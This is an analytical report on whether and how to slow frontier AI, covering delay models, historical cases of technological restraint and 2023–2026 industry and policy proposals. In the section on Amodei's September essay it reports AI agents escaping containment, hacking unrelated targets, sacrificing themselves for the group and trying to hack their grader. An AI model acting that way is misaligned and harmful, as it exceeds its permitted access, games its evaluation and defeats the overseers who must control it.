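In reply to several critics, Bostrom says he would not endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study a complicated question one part at a time. His earlier papers examined the opposite view, which gives great weight to future people, in the same way. In one from 2003, he showed that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely. He also argues that governments act more as if they served their living citizens than everyone who might ever exist. To the objection that people care about their children, he replies that they also care about their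 parents, and that the two concerns roughly cancel out.

These replies defend the paper as philosophy, and Bostrom does write that it supports no particular policy by itself. They are less convincing as a defence of the surgery comparison. If humanity went extinct, a grandmother alive today who wants her grandchildren to have children would lose something that Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Governments' neglect of the future is also a weak reason for a wise world to neglect it. Häggström's demand for consent is harder to apply than it looks, though, because a long delay would also lead to deaths, and many of the people who died waiting might have voted to go ahead.

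### What badly made restraint could cost

The only drawback of waiting considered so far is the delay itself. Real restrictions would have others, and some would get worse the longer the restrictions lasted.

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. This problem is manageable within a country, because the licensing body he favours would not build AI itself. No neutral regulator exists between countries, so the power to approve AI may end up with whoever controls the most capable systems. Governments might merge all AI development into one project, or one country might use its military superiority to hold everyone else back. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the armed forces, with less public oversight and a higher risk of coups. The reply is that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, in a few companies or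 in the country that wins. Extra time could help people build safeguards against both kinds of concentration. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date, but he remains concerned.

Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states if only democracies restrict their companies, or if a pause gives others time to catch up, though an agreement could in principle preserve each country's relative position. Some campaigners reply that the lead hardly matters because nobody will be able to control superintelligence. That is a good answer for someone who thinks loss of control is nearly certain, but not for someone who puts the risk at 20% and so expects the winner to probably stay in control. Carlsmith thinks people who care about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. The risk of losing ground is a stronger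 objection to restrictions in one country than to a joint pause with inspections.

A third danger is a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. If chips and methods keep improving while large training runs are on hold, developers could then skip several levels of capability at once, and society would have no experience with the levels in between. Governments can avoid most of this danger by also limiting the supply of chips, or by raising the permitted level of capability in steps. But if the agreement collapses, there would be no time to raise the level gradually, so a two-year pause that ends in an orderly way may be safer than a planned twenty-year pause that breaks down after ten.

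Enforcement could also threaten privacy and freedom. At a New York conference in November 2026, Hendrycks, one of the three who proposed deterrence by sabotage, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and let companies keep selling access to their models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*.

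The strength of Hodak's objection depends on what governments have to monitor. They can monitor very large data centres without surveilling ordinary people. To be confident that nobody is secretly inventing better methods, they would need much more intrusive powers, which Carlsmith finds extremely frightening. The objection is fairly weak against a short pause on the largest training runs, but it becomes stronger every year as better methods allow smaller and less visible groups to build dangerous systems.

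Finally, a pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, by which time a new group with the same preference might have replaced them. Competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body with wide powers could postpone superintelligence indefinitely.

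A rule that ends the pause when risk falls to a set level, rather than on a date that officials can move, would help. Developers must also be able to meet the standard. Carlsmith criticises demands for a formal proof of safety or near-total scientific agreement, because the losses from waiting can outweigh the remaining danger long before either is achieved. If he is right to doubt that an international halt could hold for decades, the pause is more likely to collapse than to last too long.

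Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, partly because such a pause ends by itself, but at present it could last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and a worldwide ban longer still, but with a greater danger of being abused or becoming permanent. The pauses with the fewest side effects are therefore usually shorter than the several years that Carlsmith's figures support. As a possible compromise, Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were in a close race, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

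### Why full coordination would not settle the pace

Even if every government and developer would keep to any schedule they agreed on, they would still have to choose one, and careful people with the same evidence could want very different schedules. The old and seriously ill have more to lose from a delay than the young and healthy. Bostrom thinks the poor also have more to gain from an early launch, so a government that gives priority to the worst off would go faster. A government that gives great weight to future generations would go much more slowly.

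Differences in what people value and expect matter most when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best delay for people now alive is 3.9 years in Bostrom's basic model. It stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years if they care somewhat less about the distant future, expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, or value each extra year of a very long life a little less than the one before. If the same risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay in the basic model is zero. Caring less about the distant future raises it to 29 years, and expecting a much better life brings it back to zero. Faster safety research would make it easier to agree on a pace, as well as making AI less dangerous.

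Nobody has measured how fast the risk is falling. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His admission suggests that safety is falling behind, but it doesn't show whether a year's delay would remove half of the danger or a hundredth of it.

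Since the rate is unknown, a prudent world would probably not fix a timetable in advance. In one of Bostrom's models, researchers don't know how dangerous a new system is and test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing the tests and to wait if it keeps failing. This policy resembles the step-by-step licensing that Carlsmith favours, and it works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

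Coordination would let the world choose a pace, which could be anything from a rush followed by a short pause to a delay of decades. On a fairly wide range of views, it still seems that a wiser world would go more slowly. At Carlsmith's death rate, someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects research to cut it by a tenth or more each year should want to wait several years, even if they care only about people now alive. Someone who cares only about those people, but puts the risk at 5% and expects it to fall by a tenth each year, should not want to wait at all, and could oppose a slowdown without being reckless.

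## Whether societies have held back other technologies they could build

Someone who accepts the case for waiting several years still needs a reason to think people can keep to such a delay. The best historical evidence comes from technologies that people knew how to build and expected to benefit from, but developed slowly or not at all. If a technology didn't work or nobody wanted it, its absence isn't evidence of restraint.

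### Two collections of cases

Grace's colleagues at AI Impacts collect examples of what they call resisted technological temptations. *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then picked promising ones to study. According to *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by October 2023 they had listed eleven plausible cases in addition to the three they had investigated, which were nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

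In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (April 2023), Rick Korzekwa concluded from these studies that social norms can outweigh very large incentives, especially when enforceable rules back them up, and that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. But one respected person was able to undo a strong norm against geoengineering research. Climate scientists largely avoided the subject until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

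Korzekwa also noticed that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. The licensing body that Carlsmith wants for AI might have the same bias, and could then hold back development for longer than the danger justified.

Korzekwa's main doubt about these cases is whether anyone could have captured the benefits. Challenge trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. Although society gave up something very valuable, companies may have had little incentive to pursue it.

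In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas looks more broadly at technologies that were delayed or cancelled, whatever the reason. Maas has a longlist of about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. In England, people avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than a theory of rational self-interest would predict, and better than people at the time often expected.

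Many of these delays had nothing to do with prudence. Weak batteries seem to explain the decline of early electric cars better than Maas's account, which is that people preferred petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Grace gives the example of penicillin, where Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Such cases suggest that economic pressure doesn't quickly produce every useful invention, but they don't show that people can hold one back on purpose.

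### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best example of a proven and valuable technology that caution has held back. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. In the United States, no reactor begun between 1978 and 2013 was ever completed, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, and similar groups grew into a national movement. It never won a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes for plants already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much.

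Italy and Germany rejected nuclear power more explicitly. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum. After the Fukushima accident in Japan that same year, Germany decided to give up nuclear power, and it was due to shut its last reactors in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of the German plants cost $3.4 billion a year in higher operating costs and climate damage, and led to 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion a year.

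People disagree about how much restraint, rather than ordinary cost, held back nuclear power in the United States. Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that policy choices caused the rising costs, since several other countries avoided such increases. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes promoters who oversold the technology. In the 2000s they told the American and British governments that new designs would cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, far less than builders were then achieving. By 2020 an estimate for new American plants started at more than $7,600 per kilowatt. Both explanations are probably partly right, because safety rules raise costs and optimistic promises make those costs look worse. AI Impacts leaves open whether activists deliberately used regulation to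 stop construction or regulators had no reason to care about new plants.

Each country decided for itself whether to use nuclear power, with no international agreement to hold it back. France kept its reactors when Italy closed its own. A country could go without reactors because it would pay more for electricity but wouldn't fall under the power of a neighbour that had them. Restraint therefore set the pace of adoption in some countries without stopping the technology worldwide, though it did slow development somewhat. Reactors had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but costs stopped falling around 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number of new plants.

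*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that restrictions on technology are routine. It notes that the United States strictly regulates drugs, housing and dozens of other industries, and that every state licenses hairdressers. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses the example of reactors to argue that crushing regulation can stop one industry while the rest of society carries on. Governments do often impose such restrictions, but most of them limit what people may sell or build in one country, whereas slowing frontier AI would require stopping the best developers, wherever they are, from improving their systems.

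### Human cloning and gene editing

Scottish scientists produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Cloning a person is therefore probably feasible, though it would be dangerous for the child. Dozens of countries have banned it, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a human being.

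Grace finds this impressive because countries held back without formally coordinating, even though cloning or genetically improving people might have made them more competitive. The founders of Mechanize argued that this advantage would take decades to appear. Commercial demand for cloning is also small, since most people who need help to have children want a child related to both parents rather than a copy of one. Law and moral disgust clearly discourage scientists, but scientists have had little incentive to do this work anyway.

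Gene editing is a harder test, because parents might pay to spare their children a disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against creating gene-edited babies ruined his career but did not prevent the births. A norm like this can still work well for a technology that harms one patient at a time, but it would be inadequate for one that a single developer could use to cause a global disaster.

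### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that depended on the risk, but they ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American biology, issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 American patients could buy insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

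The technology was feasible, and scientists thought it very valuable, so this was genuine coordination in which those who took part gave something up. Scher and colleagues cite it as evidence that researchers may accept limits on their own work when they aren't sure they can contain a new threat. But the full moratorium lasted only about seven months. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) cites Asilomar as one of several examples of flexible regulation that allowed an industry to grow.

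Asilomar is a good precedent for the step-by-step approval that Carlsmith favours, but a much weaker one for a halt of ten years or more. The conditions for restraint were also unusually favourable. The biologists belonged to a small community, and a few public agencies paid for much of their work. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so none of them had to justify a delay to investors worried about competitors.

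### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it to. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It now has 189 member states but no independent body to inspect them (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

The Soviet Union helped to create the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. During the 1970s and 1980s it secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop and produce weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

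Biological weapons were feasible, but armed forces disagreed about their value. The weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore asked many countries to give up something they did not much want. For about two decades it failed to stop the Soviet government, which did want them. Soviet leaders may also have been quicker to cheat because they suspected the Americans of cheating, and inspections could not reassure either side.

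The case of the Biological Weapons Convention supports those who think an AI agreement would need inspections. A biological weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory, so it is harder to identify than a large data centre, though perhaps no harder than secret research on algorithms. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) warns that the convention faces a "defining test" as biotechnology advances. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on the use of AI to make such weapons "disconnected from reality".

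### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. Maas counts between 31 and 38 countries that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, most of which later abandoned them. The weapons were feasible for many of these countries and plainly valuable to them, so this is one of the most impressive cases of restraint in either collection.

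Several kinds of pressure limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors monitor their nuclear material. The United States protected allies that might otherwise have built their own, and threatened to withdraw its support from some that tried. Cost and technical difficulty discouraged other countries. Unlike the biological weapons treaty, this system combined a norm with inspections and powerful countries that wanted to enforce it.

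Coordination slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries but did far less to restrain the countries that already had them. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for forty years, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from a handful in 1945 to about 70,000 in 1986 before a long decline to roughly 12,000. The equivalent in AI would be a world in which few countries can build frontier systems but those few go as fast as they can. Export controls on chips may produce something like that.

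In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to prevent a nuclear arms race. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had no bombs while the Americans kept theirs during the transition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that no rival will think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The review also finds that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious plans politically possible, though most of them fail.

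The superpowers left some weapons unbuilt. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States never built it. Both superpowers also gave up on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust. It is hard to credit prudence for this, because a bomb that could destroy a continent has little military use when much smaller ones can already destroy any city.

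### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of DNA and largely the same form of protein. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail.

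In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the ability to do so was at least ten years away and would take large investments. Some of the scientists had wanted to create mirror bacteria themselves, including recipients of a $3 million American government grant awarded in 2019 to build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

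So far the restraint seems to be working. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported no research group known to be still trying. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) said in November that mirror life did not yet exist and might be feasible in 10 to 30 years.

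Nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the past two years, so the restraint has not yet delayed one. It has changed the direction of research, with little benefit lost. Adamala and colleagues see few benefits in mirror bacteria, and mirror molecules, which may make useful and longer-lasting drugs, can be made without them. They therefore recommend no new limits on most research into mirror molecules. NTI also gives the "absence of practical benefit" as a reason to act early.

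Even here scientists disagree about where to stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could simplify drug manufacturing but would also bring mirror life closer. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, told BBC Science Focus that a safe limit has to be well short of the final dangerous step, because people may overstep it a little. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Swiss foundation GESDA, prefers clear, narrow prohibitions to sweeping ones, according to its *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The biochemist David Perrin doubts the danger altogether. He thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems is weak, and that several common antibiotics should still work on them.

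Voluntary restraint may also not last as the work gets easier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that promises by scientists and funders could prepare the way for government action. An article in Think Global Health says scientific self-restraint "is not enough", because a determined person could ignore it once the technology was within reach.

### Cases that the collections miss

Restraint looks rarer than it is, partly because technologies that people abandon early leave few traces. Maas observes that everyone remembers new weapons and failed treaties, while a plan that nobody carried out ends up in a footnote. Later readers may also assume that a technology went unbuilt because it could never have worked, when somebody chose not to build it.

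The way researchers gather cases makes restraint look more successful than it is. AI Impacts and Maas both looked for technologies that people had held back or given up. Neither collection counts the times that people tried to stop a technology and failed, as Britain did with its industrial machinery. Nobody has counted the total number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates were successes, they would be 80% of 200 attempts but only 8% of 2,000.

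Secrecy makes some failures of restraint look like successes. An observer in 1978 could reasonably have listed the biological weapons treaty as a triumph, because the Soviet Union was violating it in secret, and some present-day examples may be false successes too. No history can include a failure of restraint that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write about it.

The collections therefore show that restraint sometimes sets the pace of a feasible and valuable technology, since nuclear power is a fairly clear example, but we can't use them to estimate how likely restraint would be to work for AI.

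### How closely the cases resemble AI

The comparison depends on several features that made restraint easier or harder in the past. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Visibility of the work | Who can do it | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | High, but much of the benefit goes to the public | Indirect | Very high | Governments and large utilities | Slow |
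| **Human cloning and gene editing** | Low for cloning, possibly high for editing | Very low | Low until a birth | Many skilled laboratories | Slow |
| **Recombinant DNA in 1975** | Uncertain then, high later | Possible | Low, but funders could check | A small scientific community | Fast |
| **Biological weapons** | None | Disputed | Low | Many governments | Moderate |
| **Nuclear weapons** | None | Very high | Moderate, because the materials need large plants | Dozens of governments | Moderate |
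| **Mirror life** | Low | Probably low | Low | Nobody yet | Slow |
| **Frontier AI** | Very high | High | High for data centres, low for methods | A handful of companies | Very fast |

AI is the only technology in the table that combines very high commercial value with high military value. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it earned anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies can sell almost every improvement, several of them compete, and the public uses their products despite worrying about them. The useful and dangerous parts of AI are also harder to separate than those of mirror biology. An improvement in a model's ability to do research could speed up both medicine and the development of the next generation of AI.

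Restraints on nuclear technology have also been slow. Germany took about twelve years to carry out its decision to abandon nuclear power, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect twenty-five years after the first bomb. AI developers are months apart in capability, so a restraint that slow could come after they had built the systems it was meant to prevent.

Other differences favour restraint. Frontier AI depends on a few chip suppliers, so it is easier to control than biology. Supporters of a slowdown also don't need it to last forever. The gap in American reactor construction lasted 35 years, more than three times as long as the delay Plan A proposes.

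AI could also endanger the people who build it, which gives them a selfish reason to stop. AI Impacts looks for cases in which the harm falls on others, so its cases are evidence of whether people will make sacrifices because of conscience, law or social pressure. Developers and governments might show more restraint than these cases suggest if they came to believe that they were in danger themselves. Otherwise, they might race as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons.

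Restraint may also need to be more complete for AI than for earlier technologies. Korzekwa points out that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built. Two nuclear plants were about twice as dangerous as one, so stopping most plants removed most of the danger. But a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world, so a policy as successful as the one that kept nuclear weapons to nine countries could still fail.

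## Whether calls for restraint have changed the pace of AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, scientists, company employees and eventually the heads of leading companies have called for slower AI development, and a few companies have interrupted their work. To judge whether these calls and interruptions changed the pace of AI, we need to know what people asked for or promised, what they then did, and whether frontier capabilities rose more slowly afterwards.

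### Two appeals for a halt

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts would check, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly.

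No leading laboratory stopped, and no government intervened. In May, Google said that it was already training its next model, Gemini. In July, Musk, one of the letter's best-known signers, launched a competing AI company, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI had not begun training a successor to GPT-4, but he also criticised the letter, and a company that is merely between training runs is not showing restraint.

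The letter's failure is poor evidence about what an enforceable agreement could do. The signers could not check who had stopped or penalise anyone who hadn't, so each laboratory would have had to trust its rivals to stop too. But the failure does suggest that even a famous public appeal was not enough to make any developer stop first.

Amodei dismisses the idea of a pause in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection is reasonable if a pause is useful only for studying models, but lawmakers needed time too. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that government action is at least a year behind the technology. A six-month pause could have made up some of that time.

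In October 2025 the same institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 800 people had signed by the time it appeared, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

No company stopped and no country adopted the ban. The statement also demanded less of developers in the short term than the 2023 letter had. The letter's threshold, models more powerful than GPT-4, was clear in 2023, but nobody can say in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. A developer could therefore agree with the statement in principle and keep working on its next model.

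### Promises by companies and their employees

Some developers had promised to stop under certain conditions. In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety policy in which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Google, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, so each largely decided how much the promise would restrict it.

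In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which had never led it to announce a delay. Nine months later, it delayed a training run on its own. Promises can still be useful, because a rival deciding whether to slow down has less reason to rely on a voluntary delay, which the company can end whenever it likes, than on a promised one.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the American government to support international work on the methods and institutions that countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI development. Carlsmith calls this building the brakes. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

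In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who signed the letter, as saying that most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They expect AI-driven research to accelerate progress enormously and want to limit that acceleration. Even if they got exactly what they wanted, capabilities would still rise faster than in 2026, so a steady or rising pace after July is not evidence that the letter failed.

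### Why Amodei began to call for slower progress

Amodei's position changed in stages. In 2023 and 2024 he thought laws written in advance would probably miss the real dangers, so Anthropic favoured transparency. It later supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 he wanted binding rules, modelled on those for aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private body would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei thought tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but that it was too early to propose them.

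He proposed them in September and gave two reasons. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. METR's later estimate for Anthropic supports this.

The second was what OpenAI's agents had done. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. They write that the agents started hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, in July, that OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of the month, and that outsiders learned in August that the incident was much worse than it had first appeared.

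According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

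He also warned other companies not to treat this as OpenAI's problem. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had also escaped from test environments over the summer.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. His announcement had 172 million views when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He did not cite the resignation as a reason, though it had made the subject harder for any AI company to ignore.

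### The three steps in the September essay

Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had admitted METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

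In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on China in the meantime. The steps need not happen in order.

Only the first step was a firm commitment. Having evaluators present does not by itself slow a company down, but it could help other companies slow down by letting rivals see one another's progress, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to.

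Amodei said that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He hoped to gain a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and thought coordination could do this without American companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

### Support and opposition

*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported the essay by the evening of the day it appeared. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

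Public support for restraint from three rivals was a marked change from 2023. If the race is a stag hunt, that support should make restraint a little easier. But rivals risk little by voicing support as long as nobody has to act first. None of the three attached a date, a limit or a penalty to it, and within ten weeks both Anthropic and OpenAI had released more capable models.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spoke against slowing down two days before the essay. Officials in Washington then called the idea a hoax, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had posted that week about the importance of winning.

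China's government did not take up the proposal either. Amodei's framing may not have helped. In his June writing on foreign policy, he presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that keeps technology away from autocracies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* compared this to Cold War logic. A plan under which China would slow down while the United States continued to deny it chips has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan.

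Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objected to who was making the proposal. At the time, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was about to go public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether an industry in that position should regulate itself, and concludes that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

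Karpf's objection is about legitimacy, and it holds even if Amodei is completely sincere. It also supports legislation, because a company that leads the race can choose a pace that suits it, while a legislature can at least consider people who own no shares. Amodei's second essay partly answered the objection.

### The legislation proposed in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a law with five parts:

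1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models. The government could block their release, and also their training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
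4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. **Pacing.** Once models reached certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy them without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

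The fourth part, a waiting period, is the most original. AI already does some of the work of improving AI, from making chips run calculations more efficiently to writing code that filters training data, and nobody proposes to forbid all of it. But a model might also build its successor with no human involvement, and that successor might build the next. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. A waiting period sets a limit between these two extremes without requiring anyone to define how much automation is too much.

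For the fifth part, he considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for research, but was more enthusiastic about making further training depend on safety, because that would give companies a reason to make their models safer. Carlsmith's licensing proposal would give them a similar reason. Lifland prefers limits on compute because he thinks the science of assessing risk is too weak to avoid disputed judgement calls about which models are safe. A limit on compute restricts careful companies as much as careless ones, but inspectors can count chips, and nobody yet has an equally reliable measure of safety.

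Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The term means that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The tests and audits do carry this risk, because large firms can afford them more easily than small ones, although Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period fits that description less well, because it would restrict whichever company had just built the most capable model and give the others time to catch up.

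### What Anthropic did itself

In the same essay, Amodei announced several voluntary steps that Anthropic was taking. They affect different parts of its work, but news reports often treated them as one.

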